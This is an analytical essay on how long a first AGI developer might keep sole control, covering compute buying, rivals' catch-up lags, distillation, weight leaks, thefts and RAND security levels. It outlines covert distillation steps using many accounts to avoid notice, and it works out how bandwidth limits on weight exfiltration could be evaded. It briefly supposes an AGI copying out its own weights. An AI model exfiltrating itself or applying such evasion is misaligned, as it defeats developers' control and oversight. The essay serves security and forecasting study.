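|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 7 | 12 |
| 75% | 10 | 16 |
| 60% | 17 | 28 |
| 50% | Never | Never |

If a developer takes half of the new chips, its share of the total keeps rising towards 50% but never reaches it, because it started with far less than half of the old ones. Even a developer that began with 20% of world compute, nearly twice OpenAI's share, would need about five months to reach a majority if it took every new chip.

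The upper rows are hard to believe. To take all new supply, the developer would need Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's compute, to stop adding chips for themselves. If they kept a third of the new chips, the developer could get at most two-thirds and would take 13 months to reach a majority. That limit might be somewhat higher because Google rents out much of what it owns. It would be lower if the US and Chinese governments kept an American developer from renting chips in China.

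All the times in the table also assume that nobody has bought the new chips in advance. If the developer's existing orders only keep its share at 11% for the first twelve months, and it can take most of the new supply only after that, every figure rises by a year. A developer that took 75% of it would then need 22 months. The true delay might be shorter than twelve months, because customers can sell their places in the queue just as they can sell running chips, but twelve months is closer to present practice than no delay.

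Money is less of an obstacle than supply in this model. In the fastest case, the developer would have rented about 3 million H100e-years of extra compute by the time it had a majority. This would cost about $52 billion at $2 an hour, or $117 billion at the $4.50 that Google is paying SpaceX. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. It also planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. A leading developer could therefore pay for the first six months without any income from its AGI, although it would already have promised much of this money to existing suppliers.

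After that, the bills would be much larger. Running 14.3 million H100e would cost about $250 billion a year at $2 an hour. A developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $68 billion a year, would need 3.7 times as much revenue to cover this. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew almost that much, 3.6-fold, between the first and third quarters of 2026, though from a smaller base. At $4.50 an hour, the developer would need more than eight times as much revenue.

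Cloud companies would probably also want commitments for several years. Five years' rent on the 12.5 million extra chips comes to about $1.1 trillion at the lower price. Anthropic has already committed $895.4 billion through 2045, so a commitment of this size is plausible, but the developer would have to make it within months. Anthropic had to pay about 80% of an earlier, smaller total whether or not it used the compute, according to a Reuters report described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time. A developer that expected a rival to have AGI within a year might hesitate to sign a five-year contract.

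For comparison, Epoch AI worked through an example without AGI. Two developers together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. They take 30% of new supply in the first year. Their joint share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At the same rates, OpenAI alone would need more than five years to go from 11% to half. The six-month figure is shorter only because of the assumption that AGI lets one developer take nearly all new chips at once, several times the share that the two most aggressive buyers take together in Epoch AI's example.

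To get a majority within the few months Byrnes had in mind, the developer would have to buy out existing users. At the end of 2025, it would have needed another 6.3 million H100e, about 21 deals the size of the one for Colossus 1.

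## Rivals: how soon others would build an equivalent

A competitor that built its own AGI would end the exclusive period, even if the first developer still controlled every copy of the original. Each of the other four large American developers already had enough compute at the end of 2025 to count as a second operator. If one of them built the second AGI, the first outside copy and the second operator would therefore appear at almost the same time.

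How soon this would happen depends on what the competitor has to build before its system counts as an equivalent.

### What counts as an equivalent

Two systems can be equivalent in their test scores, in the range of work they can do, or in the cost of doing it. The definition of AGI is about range, so a system that matched the first AGI at coding and mathematics but couldn't run a hiring process or keep a company's accounts would not be an equivalent.

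Scores are much easier to measure than range, so nearly all published lags are based on scores, and they probably understate how far behind rivals are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run), may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic provides better software around it, but largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

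Even the lag in scores depends on the test. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. CAISI (2026), an American government centre that evaluates AI, used benchmarks from five domains. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, which is 150 for GPT-5. The table shows the lag on these measures for two Chinese open-weight models. In the ECI rows, the lag is the age of a closed model that scored slightly higher.

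| Open-weight model | Measure | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI's cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI's five domains | Best US models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | ECI | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
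| GLM-5.2 | ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The same model can therefore be three and a half or seven months behind, depending on the measure. The narrow cyber tasks give shorter lags than every broad measure except the Artificial Analysis index. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, this index probably doesn't represent the true frontier very well.

If a rival's AGI needed ten times as many chips as the first developer's to do one person's work, the rival could run only a tenth as many AGIs on the same hardware, but an AGI would still be running outside the first developer's control. The computing power needed for a capability also tends to fall after the capability first appears. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, includes a 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. If that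 held after AGI, home computers that couldn't run the first AGI might be able to run an equivalent about a year later.

### The lag today

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the highest ECI score, and the median one led for about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. This understates how long companies stay ahead, because a model's lead also ends when its own developer releases a better one. For example, OpenAI led for about seven months, from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession, though none of the four led for more than 61 days.

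A company's time in front can also differ from its rivals' lag, because it may release a better model before they match its last one. xAI's Grok 4 equalled o3's score of 147.1 in July 2025, 84 days after o3 came out, but OpenAI was still in front with o3-pro. The exclusive period depends on the lag, because a rival only has to match the first AGI, not whatever its developer has built since. Epoch AI's scores and release dates give the following times for another company to match some of the leading models.

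| Leading model | First match or better from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Grok 4 | 84 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

After GPT-4, these lags ranged from about three weeks to three and a half months, though some were effectively zero. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.6 and 155.9, and two weeks later Google released one that scored 155.1.

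Whether a rival counts as having caught up still depends on the exact rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026 and scored 161.29. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out 47 days later and scored 161.00. By the table's strict rule, Anthropic had not matched OpenAI, but each score is uncertain by several points, so in practice it probably had.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that a new training run takes about three months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, so it is unlikely to have built the model by studying and copying Gemini. The largest developers seem to reach similar results at similar times because they are already doing similar work. If so, keeping the methods behind an AGI secret would do little to slow a rival that was already partway through an equivalent training run.

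Most open-weight developers have less compute and are further behind. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. For each day, it found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available on that day. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

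The true lag may be longer than either figure. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, including closed ones, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

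There is no clear trend in how far open-weight models lag. AISI's tests in 2025 put them six to ten months behind, and its later tests on the 70 tasks found a shorter lag of four to five months. AISI also tested models in simulated networks, as The Decoder reports, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives AISI's overall range as four to seven months. But in September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October it put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index.

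Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag of open-weight models halves with each new kind of model. By their tests, open-weight models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. They took only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the first model the analysts considered a reliable agent (an AI that carries out long tasks on a computer). But by the same tests, they took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5, so the halving depends partly on which models are compared. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

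All these measures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The exclusive period depends on the second, which can be quite different. The best open-weight ECI score rose from 146.6 at the start of December 2025 to 152.7 in mid-June 2026, or 0.94 points a month. At that rate, open-weight models would need another nine months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3, about 11 months after its release.

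That extrapolation could easily be wrong, since it uses only a few models and assumes a constant rate. Kimi K3's score against Fable 5 suggests that rivals are catching up much faster. Fable 5 scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, and within two and a half months Kimi K3 was apparently ahead of Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests.

The rival that ends the exclusive period will probably be a large closed developer, since these are the closest to building an equivalent. Anyone with a few dozen suitable chips could run an open-weight equivalent, but developers might never release one, even if their models were good enough. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

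### How earlier breakthroughs spread

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists strategically important technology races in a table in chapter 5. The United States had a fission bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. The United States had a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. The Soviet Union launched a satellite in 1957 and the United States in 1958, and both sent a person into space in 1961.

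These lags also depend on what counts as an equivalent. Alan Shepard went into space only 23 days after Yuri Gagarin, but Gagarin had orbited the Earth, which no American did until ten months later. The space race is probably a better comparison for AI at present than the atomic bomb, because several companies already have the chips, the staff and most of the methods, just as both countries in the space race already had their own rockets under development. The Soviet bomb programme had help from spies, but a country that learned how to build a fission bomb in 1945 still had to spend years producing the material for it.

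GPT-3 shows how publication can spread a method. OpenAI described the model in a detailed paper in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for other developers building similar models, followed by expertise. DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, by December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI's paper, but didn't announce it for another year, so it seemed to be a year and a half behind. Meta offered researchers the weights of a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper.

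Rivals can reproduce a system from much less information than a full paper gives. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, using limited public information. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into it.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, and no other company matched the model's ECI score for almost a year. The first to match it was Anthropic, whose founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. They left well before GPT-4 was finished, so they had general experience of building large models but didn't know how GPT-4 was built. Open-weight developers took longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on a test of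 unusual machine-learning tasks.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. DeepSeek could follow so quickly mostly because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked and because, by mid-2024, every major laboratory was already publishing research on using more computation for each answer. R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI's very speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that.

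R1 wasn't quite o1's equal, however. Cloutier and colleagues scored it 12.1 points below o1 on a scale where the best model of its period gets 100. They arrive at their figure of eight and a half months because DeepSeek closed that gap only with a revised R1 in May 2025. The best-known example of rapid copying therefore took about four months if the original R1 counts as an equivalent, and about twice as long if only the revised version does.

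Knowledge passes both ways between large and small AI companies through staff moves, gossip and published research. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but the richest companies can also hire the best people from everyone else. Epoch AI therefore doubts that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference by copying. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn the answers from others.

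This is good evidence about the Chinese companies, because Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. It is much weaker evidence about the largest American developers, whose compute differs far less.

### Distillation

A rival can also learn from the model itself. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the process goes roughly like this:

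1. The rival writes or collects a large number of prompts covering the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the ordinary paid service, perhaps from many accounts so that the developer doesn't notice.
3. It keeps the good answers, including any visible reasoning, and discards wrong ones where it can check them.
4. It trains the student to predict these answers token by token.
5. It tests the student, finds what it still does badly and goes back for more answers.

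Strictly speaking, distillation means training on the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text, but training on that text is often enough. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output could transfer much of its ability to another model. That would be 400,000 answers if each were 10,000 tokens long.

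In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models. MiniMax may have got as many as 100 billion tokens, or about 10 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Google alleges that somebody sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. With answers of the same length, that would be only a quarter of what the R1 example needed, though it might be enough to copy a narrow skill.

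DeepSeek distilled R1 into several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the results show what a student model learns less well. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
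| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but is far behind on the other two tests. Small students can store less factual knowledge, and their developers may have tuned them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities.

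A student model also can't learn everything by imitation. To reason well in many different settings, it usually needs a lot of reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and is rewarded for what works. The rival has to build those tasks and pay for the training. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a rival needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

An AGI would be harder to copy this way, because the rival would need examples from nearly every kind of work that people do at computers. Much of its skill might also lie in decisions made over weeks of work, and a customer who receives a finished program doesn't see the approaches the AGI tried and dropped.

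The price might not be much of an obstacle. At 13.33 tokens per second, 4 billion tokens is about 83,000 hours of work. Before the developer adds any profit, that would cost around $83,000 if an AGI costs $1 an hour to run, and about $250 million if it costs $3,000 an hour. A large company could afford even the higher amount.

To distill the AGI, a rival would need someone to sell it the AGI's outputs. A developer that used its AGI only internally, or sold it only to vetted customers, would block most distillation, but it would have no protection against a rival that didn't need those outputs.

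### Would the lag be as short for an AGI?

The lags above run from one public release to another, but the exclusive period starts when the first AGI works, and its developer may use it for months before outsiders hear of it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Claude Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026, in which case Anthropic took another 114 days to release Fable 5.

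Only a difference between the two developers' delays changes the lag:

lag between working systems = lag between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose the leader holds its model back for 114 days, the rival holds its own back for 30, and the releases come 84 days apart. The rival then finished its model 168 days after the leader, twice the gap between the releases. If both had waited 114 days, the real lag would have been 84 days. Not all of the delay would be time with a working AGI, because developers also use these months to improve the model. Even so, a leader that was more cautious than its rival could have had its AGI to itself for several months longer than the release dates suggest.

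The AGI might also speed up its developer's research. Epoch AI thinks that the largest companies already benefit somewhat from running more of the best AIs in their own research, and that this could widen their lead within a few years even if the gap in compute stays the same.

A wider lead in capability wouldn't necessarily make the exclusive period longer. Suppose a rival is four months from AGI when the leader gets there. In those four months, the leader's AGIs might do research that would once have taken five years, and the leader would then have something far better than AGI. The rival would still build an equivalent of the first AGI at the end of the four months, which would end the exclusive period, although that might matter little to the leader by then.

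AI-run research could lengthen the lag if it began to matter before AGI. Suppose that once a company has an AI good enough to do much of its research, it needs another six months to reach AGI. A rival that gets such an AI two months later and then progresses at the same speed will also reach AGI two months later. In the meantime the gap in capability may become enormous, because the leader is on the steeper part of the same path. If the rival has less compute and progresses at half the speed, it needs 12 months for the last stretch instead of six. Its lag grows from two months to eight:

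2 + 12 − 6 = 8 months

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could be much slower than this. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had nearly the same amount of compute as each other at the end of 2025, so it isn't obvious which would be slower.

If the leader sold its AGI's labour to the public, a rival might hire thousands of copies, openly or through another company, to help build its own AGI. The leader could forbid this in its terms, but it would have trouble telling AI research from other programming. Its best defence might be to outbid the rival for the chips needed for the rival's final training run, which could delay that run by months. This would work better against a company that rents its compute than against Google, which owns its chips.

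The last part of the way to AGI may also be slow for everyone, because benchmarks test tasks that are easy to score and almost all work includes many that aren't. Two companies with equal scores might be a year apart on those harder-to-score tasks without knowing it. But a rival that knew AGI was possible could raise money more easily, stop its less promising projects and accept risks it would otherwise have avoided. The AlphaFold and o1 cases suggest this effect is real, and it would probably be much stronger for AGI.

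If AGI comes from present methods, the nearest rival seems most likely to build an equivalent two to eight months later. The lower end is close to the recent lags between releases, and the upper end allows for months of internal use or for a rival that finishes its research more slowly. This range broadly supports Byrnes's figure of a few months. A lag of well over a year would require something that hasn't happened since GPT-4, such as one company being far ahead of every other large developer or a government stopping the others.

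### If the method is new and cheap

The range would be different for the kind of AGI that Byrnes expects. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) predicts a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's than to a language model's. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train such an AGI from scratch, and that a well-optimised training run might take a couple of weeks. He thinks zero to 30 person-years of further research would separate the first impressive results from a system far better than people at nearly everything.

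He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system. If he is right, the three-month training run and the tenfold gap in compute would no longer hold rivals back as they do today. A rival could build an equivalent within a month of learning the algorithm, without the first developer's weights or outputs.

But the low cost could also keep the method unknown. A developer that doesn't need billions of dollars for chips doesn't need to impress investors or sell anything. Byrnes expects that the developer probably wouldn't sell such an AI until it was far beyond human level, preferring to spend the time improving it. Competitors would then have no outputs to distil and no public proof that the approach worked. Most of them might still be spending their money on larger language models.

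He doesn't think secrecy would last long. A group with excellent secrecy and a large lead could slow down to make its system safer, but he expects this to gain months at best. One reason to agree is that, in his account, the researchers most likely to find the method experiment with small models and publish their papers and code, so their readers would already have most of the pieces. If 30 person-years of work remained, a team of 30 could in principle finish it in a year, provided it knew which line of research to pursue.

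Byrnes gives these figures as guesses and doesn't defend the one for compute in the essay. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise very large profits, because so many people are looking for them. He expects one anyway, mainly because the brain shows that a very efficient learning algorithm is possible, and nobody yet knows how it works. This is a reason to think that such an algorithm exists, but we can't infer from it how many others would be close to finding the algorithm when the first group succeeded.

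If the method were cheap, rivals could take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year to build an equivalent, a much wider range than for language models. An unnoticed group might have the only AGI for as long as nobody else thought to try the same approach. But if the group published a paper, or an employee explained the algorithm to a friend, others could catch up after about two weeks of training on a gaming computer.

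## Weights that get out without permission: leak, theft and escape

A rival that learns how to build the AGI still has to train its own, which takes about three months with present methods. Anyone who gets the weights can skip the training and run the model immediately, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Running the model also requires its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers the architecture easier to steal than the weights, and says a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

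An intruder who breaches the developer's security may take its methods, or use the AGI without permission, and still be unable to run a copy of the AGI.

| What gets out | Who can run the AGI afterwards | Effect on the exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, published | Anyone with suitable chips | First outside copy, probably within days |
| Weights, taken secretly by a state | That state | First outside copy, and a second operator if the state uses enough chips |
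| Weights, copied out by the AGI itself | Whoever controls the new machines, perhaps only the AGI | First outside copy |
| Training methods | Nobody new, until a rival finishes its own training run | Shorter lag for that rival |
| A password or key to the running model | Nobody new, because the intruder is using the developer's copy | None |

### Two public leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. A week after that, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

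In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. An employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy. Mistral had finished training the model in late September 2023, so it stayed private for about four months.

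RAND is confident that one model then at the frontier has leaked, and thinks a second leak might also count. Its caution seems right, since neither leaked model was as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before LLaMA leaked.

Both leaks came from people outside the company who had received the weights with its permission. They are therefore a poor guide to how long an AGI would stay secret in its developer's own data centres, but they are more relevant to a developer that hands out copies. Meta offered its weights to researchers in general and lost control of them in a week. Mistral shared its weights with a few selected customers, and they leaked after four months. By the control test, the exclusive period would already have ended when a customer first ran a copy.

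A developer can't undo a public leak, and it loses control over how people use the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos says of open weights that the safeguards "are gone", and the same would be true of leaked weights.

Byrnes lists a leak as one way an AGI could reach most of the world's compute, but a leaked model might not get that far. For the hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, anyone could rent the 32 H100s it needs for about $64 an hour, so outside copies would probably appear within days. About 5,400 people each running one copy would use 174,000 H100s in total, as many as a second operator would. But most of the world's chips belong to five large American companies, which have a lot to lose in court and would probably hesitate to build a service on a competitor's stolen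 model.

It is unclear how long cloud companies would hesitate to run a leaked AGI. Lawsuits are slow compared with an exclusive period of a few months, and a company that expected its competitors to use the model might risk being sued. A government could also authorise the model's use, or forbid it much faster than a court could.

### What thieves have taken so far

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The reported cases involve methods, business documents or access to a running model.

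The most fully documented theft is from Google. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding, a software engineer there, uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at the trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, though a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. None of these accounts mentions model weights.

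While he was still at Google, Ding founded a company in China to develop systems for training large models. In a document from November 2023, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the trade secret theft. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that in October the US government sanctioned organisations connected with him. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

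Ding's uploads went on for 346 days, longer than an exclusive period of two to eight months. An employee who could copy an AGI's weights as discreetly might do so at any point in that period, and the developer would find out only after it had ended. But weights are much harder to carry off than documents, because the hypothetical model fills 2,000 gigabytes, far more than the roughly 2,000 pages that prosecutors showed the jury.

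Files like Ding's help a rival only if it has the chips and staff to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, newer methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. By this rough measure, a developer whose methods are *m* months out of date needs about 2^(*m*/8) times as much compute as the leader for the same result. With a gap of seven months, the average lag of Chinese models, it would need about 1.8 times as much.

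Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the figure much higher in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought stealing the leading American companies' methods would be worth at least a tenfold increase in the size of China's computing clusters. At the historical rate of progress, a tenfold gain takes more than two years. He expected American developers to be years ahead by the time of AGI, partly because they had stopped publishing, but the present gap is smaller. A single breakthrough could still be worth more than the average rate suggests.

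A rival with all the leader's methods would still have to complete a training run. Stolen methods can bring its lag down towards three months, but not to a few days, unless it was already partway through a suitable run. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties, former staff, and people who take bribes. Some methods have surely leaked already, but the lags measured between companies today include the effect of past leaks and thefts, so ordinary leaks are not a reason to shorten the estimate of two to eight months.

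Unauthorised use of a model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights. In April 2026 a few people gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and used that position to get in, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it had found no sign of a breach beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use Mythos only while Anthropic kept the service running and left their access open.

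Criminals steal access on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that a decoy AI server set up by the security firm Symantec received more than 127,000 outside requests. Many of the senders were looking for exposed servers or trying stolen keys. One group sent it instructions for an agent that would attack other computers for up to 100,000 steps, with the model's owner paying. If a developer sold access to its AGI to the public, thieves would probably get some of its labour without paying, but the developer could cut them off and would still hold the only copy. Such access would matter more if a rival used it for distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing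 this on a large scale.

An intrusion in October 2026 came closer to the weights, though how much closer is unclear. Researchers at a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They saw pay details, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity itself and closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached its source code or weights. Even if that is true, an intruder who can read staff messages could use them to help deceive the people who have access to the weights.

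### Five levels of security

People in the field mostly use RAND's five security levels to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Each level is the protection needed against one class of attacker, and RAND defines each class by the largest operation it could mount.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Largest operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
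| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

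Employees are in the SL3 class, even though they have far less money than a criminal group, because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. A developer at SL2 has no particular protection against them. SL4-class operations are routine for the leading states, each of which can carry out more than 100 a year.

A state could copy an AGI soon after training ends if it got into the developer's network years earlier, when the models there were worth much less. RAND notes that most groups capable of such long intrusions go undetected for years. Against a developer at SL3, an operation might take a state about a year, which is longer than rivals are likely to need to build their own AGI. But that time protects the developer only if the state starts late, or if the developer moves the AGI to new systems that the intruders haven't reached.

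When RAND published the levels in 2024, it judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. It thought standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary measures might take years, because they require changes to chips and data centres and probably help from national security agencies. Work on them seems to be at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements. Some of the RAND researchers have also written an essay for the think tank IFP calling for a national programme to reach SL5.

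RAND based its security levels on interviews with more than 30 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, which matter most here. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that made the theft a top priority.

It is hard to establish how secure the leading developers are now. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that nobody states the present levels publicly and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 gives some chance of resisting the most capable states. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted a stricter security standard, which was aimed mainly at criminals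 and other non-state attackers and did not cover states that specifically target the company. It also mentioned early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

Such limits use the size of the weights against the thief. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 AGIs, each writing 13.33 tokens per second, with about four bytes to a token. Their total output is

10,000 × 13.33 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 46 GB a day

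If the developer allows no more than this to leave, a thief would need at least 43 days to send out 2,000 GB, even using the whole allowance. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need well over a year. With 10 million AGIs, the limit would have to be a thousand times higher, and the weights could leave in about an hour. RAND's specialists disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail and greatly disrupt normal use. Both could be right about different developers, since the measure works far better for a developer running a small number of AGIs than for one serving the whole world. It also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

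RAND set its levels before AI agents became good at breaking into computers. An attacker with such an agent may now do what used to take a larger team, as Cathedral's 12 hours suggests. An AGI's developer could also use the AGI to look for flaws in its own systems, and for a while would have a better tool than any attacker. It is less certain that the developer could fix those flaws before an intruder who was already inside took the weights.

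### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the leading American company's best model, in February 2027. Agent-2 is not yet an AGI, but it greatly speeds up AI research. The company stays ahead because it has more chips and soon builds a better model.

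Kokotajlo gave his reasons in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. He said the United States and China constantly hack each other, and that each will spend more on stealing AI as it becomes more important. Almost every expert he had talked to agreed with him, he said, including people who work on security at the leading companies. The security staff told him that China had probably already got in and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". These staff saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying.

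Aschenbrenner reached much the same conclusion a year earlier. A security expert told him that even if private companies did everything they could as fast as possible, China would probably still be able to steal an AGI's weights if that was its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability of theft below 10%.

These opinions come from people who should know, but they are second-hand, and outsiders can't check them. A company with an undetected intruder looks the same as one without. Security staff also have some reason to assume the worst, because their job is to prepare for it.

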